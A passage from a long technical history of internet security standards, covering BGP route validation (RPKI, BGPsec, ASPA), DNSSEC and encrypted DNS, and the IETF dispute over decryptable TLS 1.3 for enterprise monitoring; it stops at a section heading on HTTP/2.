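If YouTube had signed a record in 2008 that allowed network 36561 to announce 208.65.152.0/22 and nothing narrower, Pakistan Telecom's /24 would have been invalid, because it lay inside that block but came from network 17557. PCCW could then have stopped the announcement by rejecting invalid routes. If PCCW had not checked, every other network that did would still have used YouTube's /22.

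This design avoids much of the difficulty of adding signatures to a protocol already in use. Separate computers check the signatures and give routers a simple list, so routers do no cryptography. Operators normally accept routes that have no record, so networks that have signed nothing stay connected. An address holder who signs gets some protection as soon as a few large carriers reject invalid routes, even if most other networks do nothing.

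The records also create new ways for routing to fail. Kent and Chi listed the registries among the possible threats, because their staff could revoke or alter certificates by mistake, or under pressure from criminals or a government. Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes an outage of North Korea's entire internet that followed a misconfigured record for the country's four address blocks.

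### How many networks sign and check

Signed records first covered a majority of IPv4 routes on 1 May 2024, 35 years after the first BGP specification (Madory, 2024, *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*). Growth has since sped up. The share of announced blocks with a valid record rose from 54.0% in September 2025 to 70.3% a year later, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026). Measured by addresses, China accounted for almost 60% of the gain. Its national registry published records for most of the country's routes in a few months, and the share of Chinese IPv4 addresses in valid routes rose from 3.7% to 83.0%.

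Fewer networks check the records than publish them. Ipregistry's *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* cites measurements in which only 12.3% of networks had full protection from origin validation and 36.2% did not validate at all. But a few large carriers carry much of the internet's traffic, and when they drop a false route, the smaller networks behind them often never receive it. IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating* reports that the carrier Sparkle began rejecting invalid routes in February 2026, joining Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada.

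IPinfo also measured how far routes travel, using several hundred routers that send their tables to public archives. A typical valid route reached 596 of them, a typical route without a record 595, and a typical invalid route two. Validation may not explain all of this difference, because some invalid routes might not have spread far anyway. Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* counts over 6,000 invalid routes on any given day, many of them operators' mistakes with their own addresses. The Italian provider WIND TRE, for example, announced 34 routes that its own records did not allow. However, IPinfo found that 71% of the routes with the wrong origin, which most resemble Pakistan Telecom's, reached only one router in the sample. Kentik separately found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet.

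### Forged paths and BGPsec

Origin validation checks only the origin of a path. If Pakistan Telecom had wanted to deceive other networks, it could have announced 208.65.153.0/24 with the path "17557 36561", indicating a direct connection to YouTube. The origin would then be YouTube's number, and if YouTube's record allowed blocks as narrow as a /24, the route would be valid and would attract the same traffic as in 2008.

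A stricter record limits the damage. If YouTube allowed nothing narrower than its /22, the forged /24 would be invalid, and the attacker would have to announce the whole /22. Routers would then choose between that route and YouTube's by path length, and only some of the traffic would go to the attacker. But YouTube's own emergency announcements, the /24 and the two /25s, would also have been invalid until YouTube published new records for them.

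In 2026 attackers forged paths on a large scale. BGPKIT's *A 2026 BGP Hijack Campaign Against Chinese ISPs* (2026) uses public archives to reconstruct a campaign by two networks against China's three main carriers. Between 10 June and 7 July the two networks announced 13 of the carriers' /24 blocks as their own, usually for a few minutes at a time. None of the 13 had a signed record, so origin validation could not reject the announcements. From 19 July the attackers left the true origins in place and inserted one of their own networks into the path as if it were the carrier's provider. They may have changed method because China had just signed most of its routes, but the archives contain no evidence of motive. On 1 August the archives contained 1,294 of the forged-path routes for China Mobile alone. BGPKIT at first searched only for false origins and concluded that the campaign had ended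 in July. A search of whole paths showed that it had continued until 14 October.

The IETF published BGPsec, its protocol for preventing forged paths, as RFC 8205 in 2017. Its design is close to that of S-BGP. Each network signs the route together with the number of the neighbour it is sending the route to. With BGPsec, Pakistan Telecom could not have produced a valid path "17557 36561", because YouTube would not have signed a route addressed to network 17557.

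Very few networks use BGPsec. A route stays signed only while every network along the way supports BGPsec, and the first one that doesn't receives an ordinary unsigned path. Two adopters with a non-adopter between them therefore gain nothing. While networks still accept unsigned routes, an attacker can also leave the signatures out. Adopters, however, take on extra work immediately. Their routers have to create and check signatures themselves, and a BGPsec update can carry only one address block. Rekhter and Li had strongly recommended packing many blocks into each message, because sending one block per message adds substantially to a router's work.

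### Route leaks and ASPA

BGPsec also does not prevent route leaks, which many operators considered a security problem. Suppose a company buys internet access from two providers and mistakenly passes the routes it learns from one to the other. The second provider then starts sending traffic for much of the internet through the company's small connection. BGPsec would not stop this because the path is accurate and every signature on it would be genuine.

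Kent and Chi deliberately left route leaks out of the threat model. They reasoned that each operator decides by its own policy whether to pass a route on, and outsiders cannot see that policy, so a router that leaks breaks no rule of the protocol. Also, no RFC had defined a leak, and the SIDR charter covered only the accuracy of the path. Kent and Chi acknowledged the operators' concern and wrote that the document should change if the charter changed and leaks were properly defined.

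The decision to exclude route leaks annoyed some network operators. On the mailing list of NANOG, the North American Network Operators' Group, one participant blamed the "carefully worded" charter and could not see how anyone could discuss path security without counting leaks, which happen "by accident all the time". In the working group, critics argued that because BGPsec extended BGP, the group was free to add a way of identifying leaked routes. Kent and Chi were right that a router cannot recognise a leak from an accurate path alone. But that was as much a reason to give routers more information as to exclude leaks, and the charter made excluding them easier. The IETF published a definition of route leaks in 2016, two years after the threat model.

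A newer proposal, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), supplies the missing information by having each network sign a list of its providers, the networks it pays to carry its traffic to the rest of the internet. *BGP AS_PATH Verification Based on Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA) Objects* (Azimov, Bogomazov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router uses the lists. A legitimate path climbs from customer to provider, may cross once between two networks, neither a customer of the other, and then descends from provider to customer. A path that descends and then climbs again has passed through a customer that should not have forwarded the route. If the lists show this, the path is invalid and the router should not use it. If too many networks on the path have published no list, the result is "unknown" and the router treats the route as if it were valid, so that a network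 without a list does not lose its connections.

The lists also catch many forged paths. If YouTube had published a list of its providers that did not include Pakistan Telecom, PCCW could have rejected the path "17557 36561" from its customer Pakistan Telecom, even if that customer had published nothing. A provider can still forge paths for its own customers, but Azimov and colleagues consider this unrealistic because the customer has a contract and can leave. They describe ASPA and BGPsec as complementary, because BGPsec proves the path a route took but does not detect leaks.

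Deployment has only begun. APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) reported that about 0.5% of networks had published a list. The European registry had begun offering the service in 2025, and the North American one followed by January 2026. In July 2026 the share was 2.54%, according to Ipregistry. The SIDROPS working group, which continues SIDR's work, had planned to send the verification draft to the IESG in March 2026. In August the draft, by Azimov and colleagues, had the group's consensus but still lacked the required write-up. On 16 November the draft was at version 29, and Zhang (2026), in *Seventy AS 0 ASPA objects, and the networks behind them*, counted lists from 4,136 networks, about 90 more than a week earlier.

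## DNSSEC: signed answers without privacy

The thieves who hijacked Amazon's addresses in 2018 targeted them because the servers there answered lookups in the Domain Name System (DNS). DNS translates memorable names, such as www.example.com, into the numerical addresses that networks need to deliver packets.

The directory is divided into zones, and no single computer holds all of it. There is one zone for the root at the top, one for each ending such as .com or .nl, and one for most of the domains below them. When someone opens example.com, their phone or laptop sends the name to a resolver, a server that their internet provider or a company such as Google runs. The resolver asks a root server, which refers it to the .com servers. They refer it to the servers for example.com, which supply the address. The resolver passes the address on and caches a copy for a while so that it can answer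 later requests faster.

In the original DNS design, every question and answer travels as a single packet, unencrypted and unsigned. *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name System (DNS)* (Atkins and Austein, 2004) describes how an attacker can exploit this. An attacker on the same network can read the question and send a false answer before the real one arrives. An attacker elsewhere has to guess two numbers, because a resolver ignores answers that do not match its question. There are at most 2³² combinations, and often fewer than 65,536 because one number is easy to predict. The attacker can also trigger the question, for example by emailing the victim a tiny image that the mail program tries to fetch. Once a resolver caches a false answer, all its users may receive it.

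### How DNSSEC signs an answer

The Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC) add digital signatures to DNS. Arends, Austein and colleagues (2005), in *DNS Security Introduction and Requirements*, describe the version that the IETF published as RFC 4033. Whoever runs a zone signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key, so that a resolver can tell whether anyone has altered a record. The resolver also has to know that the public key is genuine. For this, each zone publishes a signed fingerprint of the key of every signed zone directly below it, in what is called a DS record. To look up www.example.com, a resolver takes these steps:

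1. It starts with the root's public key, which its operator or software supplier has already installed.
2. It asks a root server about .com, receives the fingerprint of .com's key, and checks the root's signature on it.
3. It fetches .com's key and compares it with the fingerprint. If they match, the key is genuine.
4. It uses .com's key to check the fingerprint for example.com, then fetches and compares example.com's key.
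5. It uses example.com's key to check the signature on the address of www.example.com.

If a required signature is wrong or missing, the resolver returns an error instead of the address. If .com has signed a statement that it holds no fingerprint for example.com, the resolver treats the domain as unsigned and accepts an ordinary answer, so signed and unsigned zones can coexist.

Administrators can sign records in advance on a machine that is not connected to the internet, and any server can then hand them out. If the domain in the 2018 theft had been signed, resolvers that checked signatures would have rejected the false answers, because the thieves controlled the route to the name servers but would not have had the private key. Atkins and Austein preferred this design to securing each connection between servers. That would have required too much computing on busy servers such as the root's,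 and it would have protected an answer only from one server to the next, without showing that it came from the zone's owner.

### What the designers excluded

The IETF's organised work on DNSSEC began with a design meeting in Houston in November 1993. Some participants wanted to protect DNS data against disclosure, but according to Atkins and Austein, the team decided that "DNS data is 'public'" and put all threats of disclosure out of scope. It also left out access control, and kept the goals that data should arrive unaltered and that its origin should be provable.

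The group did not write down which attacks these goals were meant to stop until 2004, when Atkins and Austein did so in what they called a "cart-before-the-horse situation". Besides forged packets and poisoned caches, they considered attackers who delete records from an answer, resolvers that give their own users false answers, and denial of service. They judged that DNSSEC defended well against most forgeries, was difficult to use against a dishonest resolver, and did not help against denial of service.

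The 2005 standard has a section called "Services Not Provided by DNS Security". It excludes confidentiality and any way of treating inquirers differently. The reason given is that DNS was designed on the assumption that everybody would get the same answer to the same question, so all the data is visible anyway. The section also excludes protection against denial of service, without giving a reason, and leaves the security of zone copying and updates to other mechanisms.

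The stated reason applies to answers but not to questions. Stéphane Bortzmeyer drew this distinction for the IETF in RFC 7626 (2015), noting that the website of Alcoholics Anonymous is public but a person's visit to it should not be. RFC 2065, the first DNSSEC standard (1997), had at least mentioned questions. Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Services Not Provided* reproduces the passage, which disclaims confidentiality for "queries or responses" and suggests that IPsec might supply it. That suggestion was optimistic, given IPsec's difficulties with keys. By 2005 the list of services not provided no longer mentioned queries. Arends and colleagues wrote that the link between a user's device and the resolver needed protection against tampering but did not need confidentiality.

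### Listing every name in a zone

DNSSEC also exposed data that plain DNS had kept fairly well hidden. An administrator cannot sign a denial in advance for every name that someone might ask about, so they sign the gaps between existing names, in records called NSEC. Suppose a company's zone contains only the names alpha, delta and kilo. Someone who asks for "beta" receives signed proof that no names lie between alpha and delta, and so learns two real names. Asking next for a name just after delta reveals kilo, and repeating this process reveals every name in a zone. Without DNSSEC they would have to guess each name. Arends and colleagues acknowledged the problem, saying that it was not an attack on DNS itself but could help an attacker map a network.

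In 2008 the IETF published an alternative, NSEC3, which replaces the names in these records with hashes, scrambled values that nobody can turn directly back into names. But an attacker can collect the hashes, compute the hashes of millions of likely names on their own computer, and look for matches. This quickly reveals names such as "mail" or "vpn", but not long random ones. A server can prevent this by signing a new denial for each question, but it must then keep a private key online, and Arends and colleagues recommended keeping keys offline where practical.

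The omission caused this harm directly, because leaving confidentiality out of scope let the group publish NSEC without solving the problem. The harm is probably modest, because a secret server name is a weak defence and Certificate Transparency's public logs now contain many of the same names.

### Encrypted lookups

In 2013 Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. APNIC's *Sunrise DNS over TLS, sunset DNSSEC?* (2018), by Willem Toorop, traces encrypted DNS to those disclosures. After them, the IETF classed mass surveillance as an attack, and in 2014 it formed the DPRIVE working group. DPRIVE concentrated first on the link between the user's device and the resolver, where an eavesdropper can see who is asking for what.

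DPRIVE's first major result was DNS over TLS, published as RFC 7858 in 2016. The device opens an encrypted connection to the resolver and sends its questions through it. The connection uses a dedicated port, so a network operator can recognise and block it. DNS over HTTPS, which another IETF group published as RFC 8484 in 2018, sends the questions as web requests that are hard to distinguish from ordinary browsing. Neither protocol hides questions from the resolver.

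Encryption for DNS queries came 23 years after the Houston meeting. Different working groups developed it, and it needed no change to DNSSEC, which supports the decision to keep signing and encryption separate. A DNSSEC signature is the same for everyone and can be made once, whereas encryption needs fresh keys for every conversation. This does not excuse the delay, because nothing in the Houston decision prevented the IETF from starting a separate project to encrypt queries earlier. Queries remained readable in the meantime, as they had been before DNSSEC.

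Toorop asked whether encrypted lookups might make signatures unnecessary for people who trust their resolver. APNIC's *DNSSEC 'and' DNS over TLS* (2018) replies by questioning how one could replace the other. An encrypted connection shows that an answer came unaltered from the resolver, but the resolver may have received a forged answer. Most devices leave checking DNSSEC signatures to the resolver, and *A Survey and Evaluation Framework for Secure DNS Resolution* (2025) notes that DNSSEC then leaves the link from resolver to device open to attack.

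### Trust in a few large resolvers

Encrypting lookups also raised an objection about who receives them. In 2020 Firefox began sending its American users' lookups to Cloudflare by default, instead of to the resolver their internet provider had assigned. Critics argued that a few large companies would now see lookups from people everywhere, whereas each provider had seen only those of its own customers. Such companies are convenient targets for governments and thieves, and their failures affect more people.

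Defenders reply that internet providers, and anyone who tapped the line, could already record every lookup. They also point out that neither RFC 7858 nor RFC 8484 specifies which resolver to use. Browser makers choose the defaults. Google's Chrome, for example, switches to encryption with the user's existing provider if that provider supports it. Mozilla requires Firefox's partner resolvers to delete identifying records quickly and not to sell them.

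The defenders are right that the standards do not require concentration, but a user whose browser picks a resolver may never notice the choice. Contracts are also weaker than a technical guarantee. In 2004, Atkins and Austein listed "Betrayal By Trusted Server" among the threats and argued that switching to another resolver was not an adequate defence. They concluded that a device guarding against this threat must check signatures itself. Doing so would expose a resolver that lied about a signed domain, but would not stop one from recording the user's questions. Oblivious DNS over HTTPS, an experimental protocol that the IETF published in 2022, addresses this by sending encrypted questions through a relay. The relay can see who is asking but cannot read the question, which reaches the resolver without revealing who asked. The user must still trust the two operators not to pool what they know.

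### Signed answers as a weapon

The most studied denial-of-service danger is reflection. An attacker sends a DNS server a small question with the victim's address forged as the sender, and the server sends a much larger answer to the victim. The amplification factor is the size of the answer divided by the size of the question. DNSSEC's signatures and keys make answers longer, and Atkins and Austein predicted that this would make DNS servers more effective amplifiers.

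*DNSSEC and Its Potential for DDoS Attacks* (van Rijswijk-Deij, Sperotto and Pras, 2014) measured amplification, the ratio of answer size to question size, for 2.5 million signed domains, about 70% of the total. The domains came from six top-level domains, including .com and .nl. The study sent several types of question to their servers and to those of random samples of unsigned domains from the same six. It set the acceptable limit at 22.3, the highest ratio the original DNS allowed, with a 23-byte question and a 512-byte answer.

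The worst case was the "ANY" query, which asks for every record a name has. Its average amplification factor was 47.2 for signed domains and 5.9 for unsigned ones, and the highest was 179. At 47.2, an attacker who sends 100 megabits per second directs almost 5 gigabits per second at the victim. Ordinary address lookups grew by only two to four times, and the vast majority stayed well below the limit. Requests for a domain's keys exceeded it 37.8% of the time. iTnews' *DNSSEC abusable for massive DDoS amplification attacks* reports later figures of similar scale from the vendor Neustar, which found a factor of 28.9, and up to 217 in extreme cases.

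Attackers abused signed domains in this way in 2012, but reflection also works without DNSSEC, because attackers can register a domain and fill it with large records. The underlying fault lies with networks that let out packets with forged sender addresses. DNSSEC made the attack easier by supplying millions of legitimate domains whose large answers are hard for victims to filter. Much of the extra size was avoidable. On one server, leaving out optional parts of each answer cut the average size by about 80%, and since 2019 an IETF standard has allowed servers to give a short reply to ANY queries.

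The size problem may return when zones adopt signatures that can withstand quantum computers. *Study of Post Quantum status of Widely Used Protocols* (2026) reports that these larger signatures often force DNS to split its packets or switch to TCP, which sets up a connection first. TCP is slower, but it prevents reflection because a victim that never sent a query will not complete the connection.

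Arends and colleagues also warned in 2005 that an attacker could exhaust a resolver by making it check needlessly complex signatures. In 2024 researchers at the German centre ATHENE demonstrated such an attack, KeyTrap, in which a single crafted answer could stall one widely used resolver for up to 16 hours. The resolvers were following the standard, which told them to try every key that might fit. Developers responded by limiting how many combinations a resolver will try.

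### Whether the narrow scope helped

The exclusions probably helped the IETF finish DNSSEC. Confidentiality would have required root servers to perform cryptography for each client, and Atkins and Austein thought a similar burden would be prohibitive. Even so, the work took 12 years from the Houston meeting to the 2005 standard, and the root was not signed until 2010.

Deployment has been slower still. Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (APNIC, 2026) reports that in 2025, 36% of users had resolvers that check signatures, while 7% of domains had secure delegation, meaning that the zone above holds a fingerprint of the domain's key. A resolver operator can switch on checking for millions of people at once, but signing requires action for each domain. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that, of 3.9 million popular domains, 268,061 had published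 keys but only 203,395, about 5% of the total, had the fingerprint that lets others trust those keys. CircleID's *Pakistan's .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports that an October 2026 scan of 158,561 .pk domains found 1,230 that had signatures but lacked the fingerprint.

Differences in adoption between top-level domains suggest that DNSSEC's limited scope was not the main obstacle. In the 2014 data, 31.2% of .nl domains and 24.8% of .se domains had secure delegations, compared with 0.3% of .com domains, although all three used the same protocol with the same exclusions. Van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues noted that registries such as those for .nl and .se gave operators financial incentives to sign, and that a few large operators then signed all the domains they managed.

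Upkeep is the other obstacle. Signatures expire, and changing a zone's main key also means changing the fingerprint in the zone above, which another organisation runs. A mistake can make the whole domain unreachable for everyone whose resolver checks signatures. In CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story*, Ramil Mastiyev examined 905 domains from twelve sectors and found that 33.8% were signed among governments outside the US mandate, 20.4% among the largest cloud companies and 2.9% among sports brands. Mastiyev concluded that the maintenance burden matters more than technical skill. The sample was hand-picked, so it is weak evidence about domains in general, but the conclusion fits Jantzen and Thomassen's account of manual, error-prone procedures.

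Several national registries, including those for .ch and .se, now update the fingerprints automatically. The IETF has published guidelines for this, RFC 10026, but registries for general endings such as .com need approval from ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's names. By Jantzen and Thomassen's count, .com has 42% of all domains.

Every resolver that checks signatures must learn a new root key before the old one is retired. Atkins and Austein wrote in 2004 that changing the root key was "really hard". The latest change took place on 11 October 2026 and went to plan, despite reports of trouble on some systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

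Some engineers doubt that DNSSEC is still worth the effort. APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024) places it among technologies that are stuck in partial adoption and whose original rationale may be out of date. Web browsers already use TLS certificates to check that they have reached the right site. *Restating the case for DNSSEC* (2026) disputes that TLS makes DNSSEC unnecessary and points to DNSSEC's role in establishing trust. Certificate authorities use DNS to check who controls a domain, so an attacker who can forge the answers an authority receives may obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's site. A browser would then accept the attacker's copy of the site without a warning.

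## TLS 1.3 and HTTP/2: two decisions about encryption

Browsers check certificates as part of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts their connections to websites. HTTPS is HTTP carried over TLS. The IETF wrote new versions of TLS and HTTP between 2012 and 2018, and participants disagreed both times about how much encryption to require. The TLS working group refused to help banks and data-centre operators decrypt recorded traffic, because that would have weakened a guarantee in TLS 1.3. The HTTP working group could not agree to require encryption in HTTP/2, so the specification leaves it optional.

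### Policies on wiretapping and mass surveillance

The IETF had first debated access for third parties in 1999. A working group was designing a standard for the parts of a distributed telephone switch, and some participants asked whether to include wiretapping features. Telephone companies had long helped the police wiretap, often because the law required it. The IETF's leaders opened a public mailing list, which drew almost 500 subscribers, and then held a debate at a plenary meeting in Washington. Few people spoke strongly for the features and many spoke against them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in a show of hands.

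In RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping*, the IETF (2000) announced that it would not consider wiretapping requirements when writing standards. It thought bodies serving a single jurisdiction should design such features, because laws differ between countries. It also argued that a wiretap function weakens a system even when nobody uses it. The system can never promise privacy, because the sender must not notice the tap, and the extra complexity makes unintended flaws more likely.

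The IETF took no moral position on wiretapping, because its participants had not reached consensus on one. It encouraged companies that built interception features to publish the designs so that others could look for faults, and Cisco published its design as an RFC in 2004. The IETF also predicted that people would use wiretapping tools for purposes their designers never intended. That happened in 2004 and 2005, when intruders switched on the interception features in Vodafone Greece's telephone exchanges and listened to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

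Under the 2000 policy, wiretapping occurs only when a third party receives information without the sender or any recipient knowing, the sender expects privacy, and the third party is deliberately targeting the sender or a recipient. Random monitoring of a large population does not count unless someone then filters the results for particular people.

After Edward Snowden's disclosures, Farrell and Tschofenig (2014) addressed mass surveillance in *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258). They define an attack as behaviour that subverts the intent of the communicating parties without their agreement. The attacker's motive is irrelevant, because spy agencies, advertisers and criminals can use the same techniques, and a protocol cannot block one of them while allowing another. RFC 7258 records the IETF's consensus that designers should make mass surveillance much more expensive where they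 can. But Farrell and Tschofenig also wrote that making networks unmanageable is "not an acceptable outcome", a line that supporters of network operators later cited.

### How one key can open recorded traffic

In TLS 1.2 and earlier versions, a browser and a server could agree on encryption keys by a method called static RSA key exchange:

1. The server sends its certificate, which contains its public key. It keeps the matching private key, often for a year or more.
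2. The browser makes up a random secret, encrypts it with the public key and sends it.
3. The server decrypts the secret with its private key.
4. Both sides compute the keys for this connection from the secret and two random numbers that they have already exchanged unencrypted.

Anyone who records the connection and later obtains the private key can repeat steps 3 and 4 and read everything. According to the documentation for the TLS library Rustls, on docs.rs, losing the key exposes all past sessions that used it. The documentation also says that in 1998 researchers broke the method's padding, the filler added before encryption, and that later TLS versions kept it and added increasingly complicated advice on countermeasures.

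TLS 1.3 instead relies on ephemeral Diffie-Hellman key exchange. The two sides agree publicly on a prime number *p* and a base *g*. The browser picks a secret number *a* and sends *gᵃ* mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *gᵃ* by *p*. The server picks a secret *b* and sends *gᵇ* mod *p*. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, and both arrive at *gᵃᵇ* mod *p*. With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15, the browser sends 8, the server sends 19, and both compute 2. When the numbers are hundreds of digits long, an eavesdropper who sees both messages has no practical way to find the shared number.

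The server still has a long-lived private key, but uses it only to prove its identity by signing the exchange. Both sides delete *a* and *b* afterwards, so the connection has forward security, which TLS engineers usually call forward secrecy. The operators objected because even the server's owner cannot use the long-lived key to decrypt recorded traffic.

### What the banks wanted

The TLS working group removed static RSA from its drafts in 2014. In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy, writing for BITS, asked the group to delay its final review until it had adopted a workable replacement for static RSA. BITS was the technology policy division of the Financial Services Roundtable, which represented about 100 of the 150 largest US financial companies. Kenny (2016), a participant whose reply quotes the request in full, answered "no" because the group was trying to build a more secure internet. Kenny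 added that the banks were late, since the group was on its fifteenth draft and had dropped static RSA about a dozen drafts earlier.

Banks had been copying their servers' private keys to monitoring devices. These devices received a copy of the traffic from switches and decrypted it without slowing the connections. Companies used the decrypted traffic to look for malware, fraud and stolen data, and to find faults. Some also had to record what certain employees, such as brokers, wrote to clients. Kennedy (2016) explained in *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3* that a bank could fire an employee who got around the controls but would still be liable for the missing record.

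The need went beyond banking. In *Industry Concerns about TLS 1.3*, Ackermann (2016), writing from a health insurer's address, said the insurer had not wanted to spend millions on its debugging networks but had learned that it needed them. Fenter and Witty (2016), in *TLS Visibility Inside the Data Center*, described a company with 1,500 applications and listed health care, retail and government among the affected sectors. They asked for a new method rather than the return of static RSA, and they wanted it in an IETF standard because suppliers of monitoring products would not adopt it otherwise. They also expected regulators to apply new internet standards inside companies, so they did not see staying on TLS 1.2 as a long-term answer.

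*Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (Moriarty and Morton, 2018, RFC 8404) gives the fullest account of the operators' problems. One customer's request may pass through a load balancer, which spreads work among machines, and then through web, application and database servers. Each may open a new connection and replace the sender's address with its own. If the application's logs are poor, an engineer may have to decrypt the traffic at each stage and search for the customer's session. The companies own the data and the machines, and many require staff to consent to monitoring as a condition of employment.

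The operators had considered other ways to get the same information and objected to each:

| Alternative | Operators' objection |
|---|---|
| Monitor on each computer | Companies must keep software running on every machine, many machines cannot record all their traffic, and a supervised employee may interfere |
| Send each session's temporary keys to the monitoring devices | A large company would have billions of keys to manage, and they might arrive too late for live monitoring |
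| Decrypt and re-encrypt at devices along the route | Each device adds cost and delay, and its failure can interrupt the service |
| Rely on application logs | Programmers cannot anticipate every fault that someone will need to trace |

These objections mostly concern cost and scale, problems that other companies had found ways around. Moriarty and Morton reported that some large enterprises used monitoring on individual computers effectively. Caudill (2017), in *Publication of draft-rhrd-tls-tls13-visibility-00*, knew of extremely large enterprises that already required forward secrecy with TLS 1.2. But a company whose tools relied on copied keys would have had to pay to replace them, and the legal duty to keep records was real.

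*Effects of Pervasive Encryption on Operators* (RFC 8404) did not settle the matter for either side. Moriarty and Morton wrote that they did not endorse the practices they described, and classed decryption with copied RSA keys among "attack methods". The IETF published the RFC as an informational document, and its record for the RFC shows no statement of IETF consensus.

### Two drafts and no consensus

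The operators' first proposal, *Data Center use of Static Diffie-Hellman in TLS 1.3* (Green, Droms and colleagues, 2017), needed no change to the messages in TLS 1.3. A server would keep the same secret *b* for many connections and give copies to authorised monitoring devices, which could then compute the shared result from *b* and the browser's *gᵃ*, just as the server does. Connections from the public would still have forward secrecy as far as the load balancer at the edge of the company's network, and only connections behind it would reuse *b*.

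Green and colleagues acknowledged that this deliberately weakened the protocol. An attacker who stole *b* could read every recorded connection that had used it, so they advised replacing it regularly. They thought the alternatives were worse, because companies might avoid TLS 1.3 or hide keys inside its messages. A client that connects several times can notice a repeated *gᵇ*, but hidden keys can be hard to detect.

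At the IETF's July 2017 meeting in Prague, Fenter, Green and colleagues argued in *Impact of TLS 1.3 on Enterprise Network Operations* (2017) that the plan was not wiretapping under the 2000 policy. That policy counts access as wiretapping only if no recipient knows about the third party, and here the server knew and had enabled the access. Their reading was correct, but it did not address the concern behind the 2014 policy, because the client had not agreed to the access and might not notice it.

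Stephen Farrell, who co-wrote the 2014 policy, argued against the plan in Prague. The chairs asked the room to hum for or against working on visibility in data centres. Russ Housley, who co-wrote the draft, reported an even split (Housley, 2017). He wished the chairs had also asked about a design that needed the client's agreement, because several critics seemed to regard that as a significant difference.

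*TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2017) proposed such a design that October. A client would offer the option in its first message. A server that accepted would return the session's secrets, encrypted so that only the holder of a separate key could read them. Both client and server would therefore have agreed to the access.

Requiring the client's consent created another danger, because the client's offer would be visible to anyone watching the network. An internet provider or a government could block every connection that did not include the offer, so users would have to choose between agreeing to surveillance and losing access. With Green's draft, clients did nothing differently, so a censor could not tell which ones were willing to be monitored.

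Before the next discussion, in London in March 2018, Farrell (2018) objected in *TLS@IETF101 Agenda Posted* to giving the subject any time. A reply in the same thread said that there were vocal groups on both sides and that the session would go ahead.

According to the IETF (2018) minutes, Ben Kaduk asked why a data centre needed an option in the protocol when its machines could agree among themselves. Other participants warned that governments might force operators to share keys and that a client could not tell who would receive them. Farrell said the IETF had analysed TLS 1.3 thoroughly but had not analysed the extension, and questioned whether the group's charter allowed the work.

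Kathleen Moriarty, who co-edited RFC 8404, suggested restricting the design to servers inside a data centre. The presenters declined because some companies had clients outside it, such as payment terminals in shops. The central weakness in their case was that operators needed a standard mainly for products they did not control, where an option could spread to the public. Inside the data centre, where the operators' claim to control both ends was strongest, they could change their own software without the IETF's help.

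The chairs asked for another hum and found no consensus to adopt the draft. Two days later the IESG approved TLS 1.3, and the IETF published it that August as RFC 8446. In *the IETF participant choice* (2018), one participant wrote that nobody had yet properly analyzed the whole system, so asking the group to weaken TLS had been premature.

### ETSI's variant and what operators did next

The European standards body ETSI published its own version, "Enterprise TLS" or eTLS, within eight months. ETSI (2018) said that operators needed it for legal compliance, fault-finding and attack detection. eTLS used essentially the same key exchange as Green and colleagues, but added a notice to the server's certificate stating who might have access to the key. ETSI argued that without such a standard, companies might block TLS 1.3 and force users back to older protocols.

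Kaduk and Eric Rescorla, the editor of TLS 1.3, were by then the IETF's Security Area Directors. In a statement from the IETF (2018), they told ETSI that reusing a key violated the design assumptions of TLS 1.3 and made the variant a different protocol. They objected mainly to the name, because ETSI had assured the IETF in 2017 that it did not plan to use "TLS" for its own work. ETSI renamed the variant Enterprise Transport Security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, suggested "Extra Terrible Security" instead, and said that the variant's backers had asked the US standards agency NIST to recommend it in its guidance. In February 2019 a public vulnerability database listed the variant's lack of forward secrecy as a flaw (OpenCVE, *CVE-2019-9191*, 2019).

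The notice in the certificate gave users little protection. According to ETSI's *Middlebox Security Protocol* (2019), the variant works with any TLS 1.3 client, and clients are not required to act on the notice. A browser could therefore connect without telling the user. An annex also lets operators omit the notice if they have informed the client's operator another way, such as in a company network's terms of use.

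*ETSI releases standards for enterprise security and data centre management* quotes a critic who contrasted the IETF, whose open process had ended without consensus after more than a year, with ETSI, which had passed a standard in about the same time. The IETF could keep the capability out of its own standard, but people who wanted it could take the idea to another body.

NIST worked with companies on a different answer. The final guide, *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise* (Newhouse, 2025), appeared in September 2025. According to NIST's *Now Available*, the project demonstrated visibility inside company data centres with TLS 1.3. The methods include "break and inspect" devices, which decrypt and re-encrypt traffic, and Diffie-Hellman keys that servers reuse for a limited period. The second method is close to what Green and colleagues had proposed. Housley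 co-wrote the preliminary draft (Souppaya, Wells and colleagues, 2025) with, among others, Sean Turner, a chair of the TLS working group during the dispute.

The operators therefore got much of what they wanted without an IETF standard, but seven years after TLS 1.3, and they had to manage the keys themselves. In the meantime, companies could also keep TLS 1.2 on internal networks. Staying on TLS 1.2 is becoming less attractive because NIST links migration to TLS 1.3 with the adoption of quantum-resistant encryption. The IETF has also moved to deprecate static RSA in TLS 1.2, in *Deprecating Obsolete Key Exchange Methods in TLS 1.2 and DTLS 1.2*.

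The working group's refusal prevented a standard, widely implemented way to ask users' software for access, but it did not guarantee forward secrecy. A server can still reuse its Diffie-Hellman key, and a client cannot detect the reuse from a single connection. An IETF draft written in response to Green's proposal, *draft-dkg-tls-reject-static-dh*, argued that clients should reject such servers.

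### Why HTTP/2 does not require encryption

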